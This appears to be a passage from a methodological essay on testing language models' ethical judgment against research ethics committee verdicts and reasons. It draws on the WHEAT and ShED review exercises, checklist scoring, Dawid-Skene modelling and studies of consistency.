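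PrinciplismQA shows that a tester can score reasons at scale. However, each answer key starts from one published commentary, and another commentator might have stressed other points. Minutes from committees that reviewed the same study show how large this problem could be.

### Reasons in committee minutes

Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes of 47 reviews from ShED 19 (the herbal medicine trial), ShED 20 (the baby sleep boxes) and WHEAT. They sorted the comments in each exercise into themes and counted how many committees raised each theme.

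The fifteen committees in ShED 19 raised 130 themes, but only eight themes came up in more than half of the committees. Fourteen committees commented on the trial's objectives and outcomes, and ten on the risk of worsening infections or undetected side effects. Most of the remaining themes were administrative, including many small corrections to the information sheet. Each committee raised between nine and 37 themes.

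Trace and Kolstoe then calculated what share of each committee's themes were common, meaning that about half or more of the committees had raised them. The average share was 0.23 in ShED 19, 0.35 in ShED 20 and 0.32 in WHEAT. Only one of the 47 reviews, by a WHEAT committee, had a share above one half, with six common themes out of ten.

On these figures, boards diverge more on reasons than on verdicts. Nine of the fifteen committees in ShED 19 gave the same verdict, but more than three quarters of the themes a typical committee raised were ones that most of the others did not mention. The comparison is rough, because a committee has only a few verdicts to choose from and could raise any number of themes. Broader themes would have produced more agreement, but Trace and Kolstoe did not separate favourable comments from critical ones, so two committees could share a theme while taking opposite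 views on it. Trace and Kolstoe also cite earlier studies in which committees were fairly consistent in their opinions and often inconsistent in their reasons.

This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the proposal, in which a tester uses one board's reasons as the label. A second board would score lower against those reasons than against the first board's verdict.

Ethics boards that give different reasons don't always disagree. If one board asks about a trial's insurance and another forgets to, the second might well agree that somebody should check. A tester can therefore merge the boards' reasons into one list, but can't merge their verdicts when one approves the trial and the other refuses it.

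### A weighted checklist for WHEAT

The issues on the merged list shouldn't all count equally, since an issue that ten boards raised probably matters more than one board's complaint about formatting. A natural solution is to weight each issue by the number of boards that raised it. A model's score is then the total weight of the issues it finds, divided by the total weight of the list.

Six of the common WHEAT themes can serve as an example. The list leaves out the broadest theme, any mention of opt-out consent, because it overlaps with several others.

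| Issue | Committees that raised it |
|---|---|
| The information sheet may pressure parents to take part | 10 |
| Whether opt-out consent is ethical in principle | 8 |
| How the sheet describes risks and benefits | 7 |
| How staff record the parents' decision | 7 |
| A paper copy for parents or clinicians | 7 |
| Involvement of patients and the public | 6 |

Most of the counts come from Trace and Kolstoe. For pressure on parents, they give both "9" and "92%", which can't both be right for twelve committees. The 10 comes from Gale and colleagues, who list each committee's response to a sentence suggesting that babies might be safer in the trial than outside it.

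The weights add up to 45. A model that mentions only the pressure on parents and the ethics of opt-out consent scores 18 out of 45, or 40%. A model that mentions only the record of the decision, the paper copy and public involvement scores 20 out of 45, or 44%. The second model scores higher even though it missed the only issue that led any committee to refuse the trial.

The weights measure how often committees mention an issue, which is an imperfect guide to how much it matters. One remedy is to give extra weight to any issue that led a board to refuse. If the ethics of opt-out consent gets double weight, the first model scores 49% and the second 38%.

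A leave-one-out comparison works here too. With the original weights, the twelve committees together earn 302 of a possible 495 points, so a model that scores 61% on this checklist matches a typical committee.

A model could reach 100% by listing every concern it can think of, so the tester should limit how many it can list. The average WHEAT committee raised about 19 themes, which would be a fair limit.

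A high score on the checklist shows that a model has noticed the issues, but not that it has weighed them well. One WHEAT committee wrote that opting out "does not seem to be ethical" and asked for opt-in consent, then approved the trial after the researchers sent more evidence. Another asked for the same change, received the same standard defence and refused approval. Both committees would get the same credit for spotting the issue. Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions ended in different verdicts. To learn how a model weighs the issues, a tester also has to ask for its verdict and the argument that connects the issues to that verdict.

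### Stock answers and strict keys

Scoring against a checklist also has a trivial baseline, comparable to the program that always answers "provisional". Trace and Kolstoe list fourteen common themes for ShED 20. Four are specific to the study: the use of the sleep box, its position, training for participants, and the vouchers offered as an incentive. The other ten, such as data protection, recruitment and the number of participants, would apply to almost any study with a questionnaire. A program that produced those ten headings for every application, without reading it, would get 69% of the available weight, compared with 63% for the committees when scored against one another.

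A tester can keep generic answers from scoring by giving credit only for a specific problem in the file. "Data protection" would get no credit, while pointing out that the form doesn't tell mothers when staff would have to break confidentiality could get full marks. Giving less weight to issues that boards raise on most studies would also help, just as kappa corrects for a verdict that boards give most of the time.

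Stricter marking has a drawback, however, as the history of one large benchmark shows. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios, with at least 20 per scenario. They weighted each criterion by its importance to a perfect answer, which avoids the problem with counting mentions. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) then examined why strong models scored only about 60% to 75% against these criteria.

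Researchers asked models to write scoring criteria for a dilemma, as the experts had done, instead of an essay about it. On a sample of 100 cases, the criteria from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points. The same models' essays had covered 68% to 72%. The essays left out many points that the models could identify when asked for a list. Committee minutes are closer to a list than to an essay, so a tester comparing a model with committees should ask it for a list of concerns.

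Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 check whether each expert criterion was general enough to fit most good answers, as the benchmark's own instructions required. After a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro, they rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although the answers were the same. GPT-5.4's own score also rose, which is a reason for some caution, but its gain was close to the average.

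The new criteria may be too easy, since Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores 89 on them and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90. Loose criteria may not separate good answers from mediocre ones, but a good answer can lose points for its wording if the criteria are too strict. Testers could check for both problems by scoring some real committees' minutes with the same criteria.

A model's answer may also include valid points that are missing from the key. In another set of 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar found more than twice as many points unique to the models' criteria as points unique to the experts'. Many of the models' extra points were general advice about reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some may not count as moral considerations. But if an answer identifies a real risk that twelve committees overlooked, the model should get credit for it. People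 need to read the unlisted points before the tester counts them as errors.

### Finding problems in research applications

Several groups have tested models on the documents that ethics committees review. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) gave four models seven validated case studies and asked about the choice of participants, their vulnerability, what the consent form should disclose, the balance of risks and benefits, and whether a placebo was justified. All four models answered every question, mostly in similar ways. With a single prompt, their answers about placebo use, possible risks and ways to reduce those risks were weaker in some cases. Further prompts improved the answers.

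Those further prompts make the result hard to use as a measure of skill, because a questioner who knows what is missing can keep asking until the model supplies it. The original questions also identified issues for the models to address. A model that can say whether a placebo is justified when asked might not have raised the issue unprompted.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* (2025) tested three models on a narrower task, checking the participant information sheets of six clinical trials against Health Research Authority standards using 32 fixed questions. Two reviewers, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated 78% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers "very good", compared with 57% for ChatGPT-4o and 45% for Microsoft Copilot.

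The questions cover useful office work but have little to do with moral judgment. They ask, for example, whether the sheet defines its abbreviations, uses British spelling and includes the standard text on data. One asks the model to find the section on risks, but none asks whether those risks are acceptable or understated.

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether models could extract basic facts from Japanese research documents. GPT-4o described the study design and the risks and benefits accurately in all ten runs, and the aims and background in eight. A single assessor marked the answers, without comparing them with any board's review. GPT-4o listed two benefits to participants every time when given a detailed prompt, but between three and eight when given an ordinary one. A model's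 score on a checklist could therefore depend on how much the prompt encourages it to write.

*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system to assist Chinese ethics committees, includes the closest thing to a test with boards' reasons as labels. Experts read 100 real applications, with identifying details removed, and marked which rules each one broke, where the evidence was and why it mattered. A tester can then count both the violations a system misses and the ones it invents. However, these labels cover only low-risk studies and explicit rules, which leaves out most of the questions that divide committees.

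For harder cases, Ding and colleagues had senior ethicists write ten fictional proposals, because they could find no public records of committee deliberations. Such records are rare, but Gale and colleagues published the minutes and correspondence of all twelve WHEAT committees with their paper. A tester could build a first checklist from those files, though the files may be in models' training data.

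## What a split verdict shows: error, procedure or principle

Two ethics committees reviewing the WHEAT trial asked for opt-in consent. The researchers gave both the same reply, but only one committee then approved the trial. Whether a tester should count the other committee's refusal as a wrong answer depends on why the two disagreed.

If most splits come from mistakes that boards make independently, the majority label is the best answer available. If most come from moral disagreement, the tester should use the distribution of verdicts, or accept any verdict within the range. If most come from how boards apply their procedures, verdicts are poor labels for moral judgment under any scoring rule.

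### Six sources of disagreement

Sometimes a board lacks a fact. In ShED 19, the researchers had worked to find a consistent and regulated supply of the Chinese herbs, but five of the fifteen committees still wanted evidence that the medicines regulator had approved them. A short conversation might have settled this. Trace and Kolstoe cite an earlier study in which applicants who attended the meeting were more likely to get a provisional opinion instead of an unfavourable one.

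Boards can also be careless. The committee studied in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* often failed to flag critical ethical deficiencies, and it worked without the lay members its own procedures required. A more careful board with the same moral views would have given some of those applicants a different answer.

Boards may read the same rule differently. Committees in ShED 19 disagreed about what counts as "storage" of human tissue under the UK's Human Tissue Act. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* (2019) describes the same problem on a larger scale in a study of the genetics of sepsis. Italy and Israel had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently, and only some of the willing hospitals got approval.

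Severity is a board's tendency to refuse studies or demand changes, whatever the case. Two boards may agree on everything that is wrong with a study, and the more severe one will still give an unfavourable verdict while the other gives a provisional one.

Boards can also disagree because local facts differ. A board may know that its hospital has no interpreters for many of the patients a study would recruit. If it refuses the study and a board elsewhere approves it, both may be right, because they are judging different situations.

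Finally, boards may know the same facts, read the rules in the same way and still disagree about what is right.

Missing information and carelessness are errors, and differing readings of a rule are mostly procedural. Severity is harder to classify, because a severe board may believe that participants deserve more protection, which is a moral view, or it may just write "unfavourable" out of habit where other boards write "provisional".

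### Differences worth accepting

*Research ethics committees: Differences and moral judgement* (Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin, 2004) gives three arguments for accepting some differences between committees. The argument from justice is that populations differ, so a committee may be right to adapt its verdict to local circumstances. The argument from moral pluralism is that some values have no common scale, so two committees can weigh them differently without either being mistaken. The argument from due process is that the outcome of a review is not necessarily what matters morally. On this view, a researcher is entitled to a fair and careful hearing, and two such hearings can end differently.

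A tester who accepts all three arguments has to handle each differently. Local circumstances belong in the case description, so that the model has the information the board had. Pluralism supports scoring the model against the distribution or range of verdicts. Due process is a reason not to score verdicts at all, since a model could reach the same verdict as a board without considering the case fairly.

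The arguments also have limits. The argument from justice does little to justify the split over WHEAT, because in the UK a single committee's approval covers every hospital in a trial. Each committee was deciding for premature babies across the country, so local needs can't explain a refusal. Pluralism excuses a split only if it comes from a difference in values. A committee that overlooked a page of the protocol has made a mistake, even if the question was hard. Angell and colleagues likewise accept that differences in moral judgment may be unavoidable or even desirable, but say that carelessness, irrationality and conflicts of interest should be reduced or removed.

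The due process argument is the least reassuring for study participants. Trace and Kolstoe point out that inconsistent review can lead to unequal treatment of participants, and giving the researcher a fair hearing doesn't change that.

*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes the dilemma behind these arguments. Boards can decide by algorithm, which guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, or they can use discretion, which allows for those factors but makes decisions inconsistent. The paper compares this with criminal sentencing, where judges face the same choice. The comparison helps testers see that discretion explains why verdicts differ but doesn't show that every judge or board used it well.

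### Reasons for the WHEAT refusals

WHEAT is the best evidence that some split verdicts come from disagreements over principle. All three refusals were over opt-out consent, and Gale and colleagues published what each committee wrote.

- **Committee 4** accepted that opt-out consent can be justified, but not in this trial. It worried that parents would take the opt-out design as a sign that there was no risk, and it wanted them to sign something to show they had understood.
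- **Committee 7** reasoned that the researchers had an opportunity to ask parents for consent and therefore should.
- **Committee 8** rejected the whole idea, calling it "recruitment without consent". It added that written consent would protect researchers if parents later took action against them.

Missing information probably doesn't explain the first two refusals, because the researchers attended both meetings in person and then answered in writing. Lack of expertise isn't an obvious cause either, since Committee 7 was one of the committees with experience of research on children.

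Committee 8's refusal is harder to interpret, because it refused without any correspondence. It might have changed its mind, as Committee 12 did after seeing more data on opt-out consent in this setting. Committee 5 asked for further justification and then accepted the design, on condition that parents received a card explaining how to opt out. At least part of the original disagreement was therefore about evidence, and the researchers resolved that part by supplying it.

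The remaining disagreement could be partly about rules. Gale and colleagues argue that opt-out consent is consistent with national and international guidance for trials that compare standard treatments. If so, a critic could say that the three committees misapplied the guidance. However, Gale and colleagues were also the applicants, and they call for clearer guidance on opt-out consent. Even perfectly clear guidance would settle only what the committees should decide under the rules, not whether Committee 7 was wrong to think that parents should be asked whenever they can be.

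### Splits with less obvious causes

Other splits are harder to explain. In ShED 19, Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why six committees refused while the other nine gave a provisional opinion. The committees that refused seemed to raise more concerns, but there were too few refusals for a statistical test. The refusals could reflect real objections to the trial, a lower threshold for refusing, or frustration at not being able to question the researchers.

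In ShED 20, the five refusals had clearer grounds. Some committees refused because they doubted the baby sleep boxes were safe, and others because the study would include vulnerable young mothers. Other committees thought the research needed to include these mothers. That looks like a moral disagreement about whether to protect a vulnerable group by excluding it from research or to include it so that it can benefit. Better evidence might have removed the doubts about safety.

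REC3 may have been more severe than the other two committees that considered the 18 applications, but its record could easily be luck. It gave five of the nine unfavourable verdicts. On four applications only one committee refused, and REC3 was that committee three times. If the number of refusals on each application were fixed and chance decided which committees gave them, one of the three committees would give at least five refusals about 23% of the time. REC3 also gave the only favourable verdict, which a uniformly severe committee would be unlikely to do.

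The table of verdicts contains stronger evidence of procedural differences. None of the 18 applications was approved by one committee and refused by another. Four of the seven splits were between "provisional" and "unfavourable", and one was between "provisional" and "favourable". Application 12 split only because REC2 declared it outside its remit, which is a view about the committee's job rather than the study. REC2 also declared application 9 outside its remit, but REC1 refused that one and REC3 gave it a provisional opinion. Committees that split between "provisional" and "unfavourable" may agree about what is wrong and disagree only about whether the researchers can fix it.

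A follow-up study, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), partly supports this reading. It compared the ethical issues raised in all 54 letters that the three committees wrote about these applications. Informed consent came up most often, followed by scientific design and conduct, the care and protection of participants, confidentiality, recruitment and documentation. Considerations about the wider community came up least. The committees varied in the problems they identified and the remedies they recommended. The study suggests that some principles are more institutionalised than others, and it argues against treating inconsistency as proof of incompetence or caprice.

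Two committees may share a moral concern but differ over the practical solution. For example, one may tell a researcher to rewrite the consent form while another tells the researcher to redesign the recruitment. Their verdicts can differ for the same reason, so conflicting labels may not reflect a moral disagreement.

Splits in first verdicts seem to be largely procedural, while splits in the one good set of final verdicts seem to be largely principled. This judgment is based on four small exercises, and a different choice of applications could change it. Still, it gives testers a reason to prefer final verdicts, since correspondence removes some of the disagreements that have nothing to do with ethics.

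### The Dawid-Skene model

Statistical models can also help separate the sources of a split verdict without recorded reasons. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, where they applied it to patient records. Doctors who question the same patient can record different answers, and the true answer may be unknown. The model estimates the true answers and each doctor's error rates together.

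Applied to ethics boards, it assumes that every application has one true verdict and that boards make their errors independently once that verdict is fixed. It also assumes that each board has stable error rates. The procedure is as follows:

1. Guess the true verdict on each application, for instance by taking the majority.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out how often each board gives each verdict on each kind of application.
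3. Use these rates to calculate how probable each true verdict is, application by application.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example of step 3 that works equally well with boards. Suppose 20% of applications deserve refusal and three boards have these rates:

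| Board | Refuses studies that deserve it | Refuses other studies | Verdict on this study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Refuse |
| B | 65% | 30% | Refuse |
| C | 90% | 20% | Do not refuse |

Multiply the chance that a study deserves refusal by the chance that each board would then give the verdict it gave, and do the same for a study that does not deserve it:

Deserves refusal: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

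Does not: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the study deserves refusal is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. Under the model, the study is probably acceptable even though the majority refused it, because A and B often refuse acceptable studies and C rarely approves a bad one. The model corrects for severity by giving a refusal from a severe board less weight than one from a board that seldom refuses.

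#### Fitting the model to the 18 applications

The English data show what happens when the rates are unknown. Count each verdict as either a refusal or not a refusal. Two applications, 2 and 6, have a majority for refusal, so step 1 treats those as the ones that deserve it. Step 2 then gives these rates:

| Committee | Refused the two that "deserve" it | Refused the other sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| REC1 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
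| REC2 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| REC3 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |

REC3's severity appears as a 19% rate of refusing acceptable studies. But REC2 happened to side with the majority every time, so its estimated error rate is now zero. In step 3, REC2's verdict therefore settles every application with 100% certainty, and the procedure stops. The tester gets back the majority labels with a certainty that two refused applications are too few to justify. If REC1 had also refused application 6, its estimated rate of catching bad studies would have risen from 50% to 100%.

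This method needs at least three boards, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains. With two possible verdicts, the model has two unknown rates per board plus the share of studies that deserve refusal, which makes seven unknowns for three boards. Three boards can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers, and estimating the unknowns uses all of them, leaving none to check whether the model is true.

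For the 18 applications, matching all seven numbers exactly requires REC2 to refuse 137.5% of the studies that deserve refusal, which is impossible. Such a result can mean that the sample is too small or that the assumptions are wrong, and 18 cases are too few to tell which.

The problem gets worse as the number of possible verdicts grows. According to *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a different way to combine the ratings of AI judges, each judge in the Dawid-Skene model has K(K − 1) unknown probabilities when there are K categories. With three possible verdicts, each board has six unknowns, so three boards have 18. The shares of applications for which each verdict is correct add two more, so the tester would be estimating 20 unknowns from 18 applications.

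#### The assumption of one true verdict

The main difficulty is that the model can't show whether splits are errors, because it counts every departure from the estimated true verdict as an error. A larger sample would not fix this. Suppose a few boards refuse, on principle, every trial that uses opt-out consent. If most boards approve such trials, the model will estimate that the few often refuse acceptable studies, and it will give their refusals less weight.

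Kohli shows how strong this effect can be in two datasets where many people judged whether content was safe. Although people often disagreed, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It did so by treating the judges as unreliable, estimating that they recognised safe content only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli adds that this isn't a failure if a true answer exists, since the model is meant to find it.

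The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that studies fall into separate classes. *AGORA* notes that the model is wrong if quality is a matter of degree. Ethical acceptability may well be a matter of degree, in which case boards could agree about how good a study is but draw the line between "provisional" and "unfavourable" in different places.

### Cultural consensus analysis

A related method does test whether there is a single set of answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder designed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who ask people about their culture without knowing the correct answers or which people are well informed. The analysis estimates an answer key and each person's competence, the probability that the person knows an answer without guessing.

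It assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's competence is the same on every question. In its simplest form, it also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options. Two people then match whenever both know the answer, and otherwise match only by luck. If their competences are D₁ and D₂ and there are L options, they match with probability

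m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

which can be rearranged to remove the lucky matches:

(Lm − 1) / (L − 1) = D₁D₂

If there is one answer key, the corrected match rate of every pair should equal the product of the pair's two competences, so that assumption can be tested.

Four hypothetical boards each choose between approving and refusing. A and B agree on 90% of cases, as do C and D, but every other pair agrees on only 50%. The corrected rates are 0.8 for the first two pairs and 0 for the rest. The competences of A and B must multiply to 0.8, so each must be at least 0.8, and the same is true of C and D. The product for A and C would then have to be at least 0.64, but it is 0. No single answer key fits these boards, which seem to belong to two camps with different standards.

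When there are many boards, researchers use factor analysis to check all the pairs at once. A common rule of thumb is to accept a single answer key if the largest factor is at least three times as large as the next and no board has negative competence.

Three boards are again too few to test for a shared standard. They form three pairs and have three competences, so the equations have an exact solution whenever all three corrected rates are positive. For the English committees, with the one favourable verdict counted as provisional, the corrected rates are 0.75 for the pair REC1 and REC2 and 0.58 for each of the other two pairs. Competences of 0.87 each for REC1 and REC2 and 0.67 for REC3 fit these rates perfectly, but this is no evidence that the committees share a standard.

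The assumption about guessing is also badly wrong for research ethics committees. An unsure committee usually gives a "provisional" verdict, which is meant for such cases, rather than choosing evenly among the verdicts. Committees choosing at random with this bias would still match about 66% of the time, and the formula would give each a competence of 0.70, slightly higher than REC3's. A tester would need a version of the model that allows for the bias, or a set of cases in which no verdict is so common.

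Even a good test would leave some questions open. Romney and colleagues caution that a poor fit may mean that people don't share the relevant knowledge, that the subject has no agreed answers, or that something else has gone wrong. If boards split into two camps, they might be following different laws rather than different moral principles. When the fit is good, the answer key still records only what a culture regards as correct, which may be morally wrong.

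### Data that would separate the sources

Better statistics can't make up for the missing data. To find out why boards disagree, somebody would have to put many cases before many boards, repeat some of the reviews and record the reasons in more detail than minutes usually do. Each source of disagreement should then leave a different trace:

| Source | Evidence for it | How to treat the split |
|---|---|---|
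| Missing information | The split shrinks after every board gets the same answers from the researchers | Use final verdicts |
| Carelessness | A board changes its verdict when it reviews the same file again | Use the majority |
| Reading of a rule | Boards cite the same rule but apply it differently | Leave the case out of a test of moral judgment |
| Severity | A board is stricter than others on unrelated cases | Correct for each board's refusal rate |
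| Local facts | The split disappears when every board judges the same location | Add the facts to the case |
| Moral disagreement | The split survives all of this, and the boards give opposing moral reasons | Use the distribution or the range |

Repeat reviews are especially useful for telling whether a board disagrees with others out of carelessness or principle. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist James Boster led people through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop. The people who agreed most with the group on the first test also agreed most with themselves on a second one, which suggested that they knew more about manioc. A board that disagrees with others out of carelessness should likewise disagree with its own earlier verdicts, while one with a principled objection should give the same verdict again.

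A board's reasons need to include what would change its mind. Committee 4 could have said whether any evidence about opt-out consent would have persuaded it, which would have shown whether its objection was about facts or values. Existing records rarely include this. Trace and Kolstoe note that minutes don't show how a discussion developed or who took part in it, and the Kyrgyz committee did not explicitly cite national or international guidance in its letters.

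The biggest obstacle is the number of cases needed. A tester needs roughly 96 studies that deserve refusal to estimate, within about ten percentage points, how often one board refuses such studies, even if everyone already knows which ones they are. If two in every 18 applications deserve refusal, as the majority verdicts in the English study suggest, the board would have to review about 860 applications. At six a month, that would take twelve years. A practical study would have to include far more studies that deserve refusal than boards normally see, and probably use shorter files, although these would leave out some of the details that careless boards miss.

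## Whether models should be as consistent as boards, or more so

When a board gives two different verdicts on the same file, chance probably influenced at least one of them. Checking for this by submitting the same file twice is hard with a board but easy with a model. The check needs no label, because the tester compares the model's verdicts only with one another. Consistency is therefore an appealing standard for a tester who can't settle on right answers, though it is less clear whether a model should be only as consistent as boards or more so.

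### Four meanings of consistency

People call a judge consistent for different reasons, and a model can pass one of these tests while failing another.

| Kind | How to test it | What the tester has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Give the model the same case several times | Nothing |
| Like-case consistency | Give it two versions that differ only in a morally irrelevant detail | Which details are irrelevant |
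| Response to a relevant change | Change a fact that matters | Which facts matter, and in which direction |
| Agreement with other judges | Compare its verdicts with theirs | Whose verdicts count |

A tester needs labels to measure a model's agreement with other judges, but can measure its repeat consistency without them by putting each case to the model in several separate sessions and counting how often two runs match. Three runs per case can easily miss a problem, because a model that reverses its verdict in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of giving the same verdict three times in a row. Sixty runs would reveal at least one reversal 95% of the time.

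Testing whether a model treats like cases alike requires matched pairs, such as two copies of an application that differ only in the hospital they name. A model may change its verdict from run to run, so the tester should check whether verdicts differ more often between the two versions than between runs of the same version.

A relevant change to a case should sometimes alter the verdict, and the tester can check whether the verdict moved in the right direction without knowing the right answer to either version. If a model approves a trial, it shouldn't refuse the same trial after the researchers add a safeguard that has no drawbacks. VALUEPRISM's reversed dilemmas were a test of this kind, and three leading models changed 23% of their answers in response.

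These tests still depend on someone's view of what matters. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022), a paper on automated hiring and lending, discusses the legal scholar Peter Westen's objection that cases are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike to a widget factory, but not to a men's basketball team. Similarly, two trials with the same risks but different consent procedures may be alike to an insurer and different to an ethics board. Still, it is easier to agree that a hospital's name is irrelevant than to agree on whether opt-out consent is acceptable.

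### Five models on 60 dilemmas

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, tested whether five models gave the same answers when asked again and whether they agreed with one another. They published the audit in October 2026, but all five models date from 2025 or earlier. They wrote 60 dilemmas, each with a scenario of about 18 words and a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. Each model answered every case three times, at a sampling temperature of 0 to keep random variation low.

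| Model | Same answer in all three runs | Answered yes | Median stated confidence | Cases on which it alone disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 44% | 0.85 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 39% | 0.95 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 39% | 0.82 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 42% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 17% | 0.80 | 13 |

The models usually gave the same answers across the three runs, but their stated confidence poorly predicted which were most consistent. Gemini was the most confident and changed its answer on six cases, while Claude was the least confident and never changed an answer. Claude declined to answer one research ethics case in all three runs, which left 59 cases for comparing the models.

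On those 59 cases, pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Much of the disagreement came from the small model Llama-3-8B. In 12 of the 13 cases where it disagreed with all four other models, it said no and they said yes. The published counts imply that those four agreed with one another 86% to 88% of the time.

Agreement was lowest on research ethics, where two models matched 60% of the time and kappa was 0.18. Two WHEAT committees drawn at random match at almost the same rate, 59%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The models answered nine different one-sentence cases, and the 95% interval for their agreement is 47% to 76%.

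Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no reference answers, so their figures don't show which model was right. The cases are also so short that a model has little text to be inconsistent about. A trial protocol can be hundreds of pages long, and a model that notices a problem on page 140 in one run may miss it in the next. The team suggests using its cases as templates for matched pairs that differ in one sensitive attribute, which would extend the audit to whether models treat like cases alike.

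### The missing human figure

No published study appears to have had one ethics board judge the same case twice. All the exercises described so far compared different boards. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reviewed 19 empirical studies of the committees that approve animal experiments, and the studies of inconsistency it describes also compared different committees. In one, by Plous and Herzog, American committees reassessed real protocols that another committee had already judged, and the second verdicts had no significant relation to the first. This result doesn't show how often a committee would contradict itself.

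In Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*, a practitioner named Hedrick says that nobody can eliminate inconsistency completely, "even within the same IRB", but she doesn't say how often it occurs.

*Bridging health technology assessment (HTA) with multicriteria decision analyses (MCDA)* provides the closest human figure for consistency, from a Canadian drug coverage committee whose members rated the painkiller tramadol twice. The reliability of their overall ratings was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect, based on nine pairs of ratings. Individual ratings changed, but the group's average was 0.44 both times. A committee's verdict may therefore be steadier than its members' opinions, but one drug is weak evidence for that, and the members were not judging an ethical question.

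The verdicts on WHEAT don't show how often a committee would repeat its own verdict. Suppose each of the twelve committees had a 25% chance of refusing the trial on any given day. A committee would then repeat its verdict only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If instead nine committees would always approve and three would always refuse, each would repeat its verdict every time. Both explanations fit a nine-to-three split. The reasons the refusing committees gave make the second more plausible, but only a repeat review could measure how consistent they were.

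No figure exists for how often a board reaches the same verdict when it reviews a case again. A tester can therefore report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer three times on 59 cases, but not that it was more consistent than a board. If a board's true repeat rate is about 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take roughly 60 repeated cases, enough to fill one English committee's agenda for ten months.

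The repeat reviews would also have to come late enough for members to forget the first one, and by then some members may have been replaced. If the verdict changed as a result, *Are the criteria for approval sufficient to protect research participants* (2022) would count that as a fault in the process. It treats ethics review like any other process that needs quality control, and argues that verdicts should not vary much with the board's composition, the meeting or the order of the agenda.

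### Reasons to demand more of a model

A tester can still set a standard for consistency without knowing how consistent boards are. If a board approves one study and refuses another that is alike in every relevant way, the refused applicant has a fair complaint. *Managing What You Can't Measure* argues that a board's decisions on similar issues should be consistent over time unless the facts of the protocol or new ethical arguments justify a difference. It attributes inconsistency partly to poor records, which give boards little access to their own earlier decisions.

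A model's operator has less excuse for inconsistency than a board does, because the operator can store every verdict, rerun any file and test each application with irrelevant details changed before anyone acts on the answer. No board could review every application five times to check its consistency. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* points out that people rely on hunches, have prejudices and act inconsistently, so it is hard to see more systematic and consistent decisions as a step in the wrong direction.

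Creel and Hellman give less weight to the demand for like treatment. If an employer's software rejects one of two equally good applicants, they argue, the software just works less well than it could. The employer loses a good worker, but has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. They make an exception for employers who have promised to use certain criteria, and for settings such as criminal justice, where people have a right to accurate decisions.

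Ethics boards seem closer to these exceptions than to an ordinary employer. They work under published guidance, and their purpose is to protect participants while letting worthwhile research go ahead. A board that treats similar studies differently may expose one group of participants to a risk that it protects another group from. The case for consistency is therefore stronger here than in hiring, and stronger still for a model that can easily be consistent.

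### Training a model on past decisions

In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) propose language models built for individual review boards. A developer would train a general model first on research regulations and the literature on ethics review, then on one board's procedures, minutes and past decisions. The model would also search a database of earlier cases and policies whenever it answered.

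The finished model could screen applications for missing information, write a preliminary review and answer members' questions during a meeting. It could also compare the board's draft decision with earlier ones and flag any departure from precedent. The board would then either explain the difference or reconsider. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the proposal for consistency, because it gives the board a reason to look again but leaves the decision with the board.

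Kolstoe, who chairs a research ethics committee and co-wrote the analysis of the English exercises, makes a similar argument in The Conversation. An AI system trained on many earlier protocols and decisions could read long documents quickly, find the ethical issues and suggest solutions. He thinks this would probably make review far more consistent. Like Porsdam Mann and colleagues, he would leave the final decision to people.

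Neither piece reports a test, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies. They also expect limited gains. A model might make one board more consistent over time, but boards that weigh a risk to someone's reputation or privacy differently from one another would probably still do so, each using its own model.

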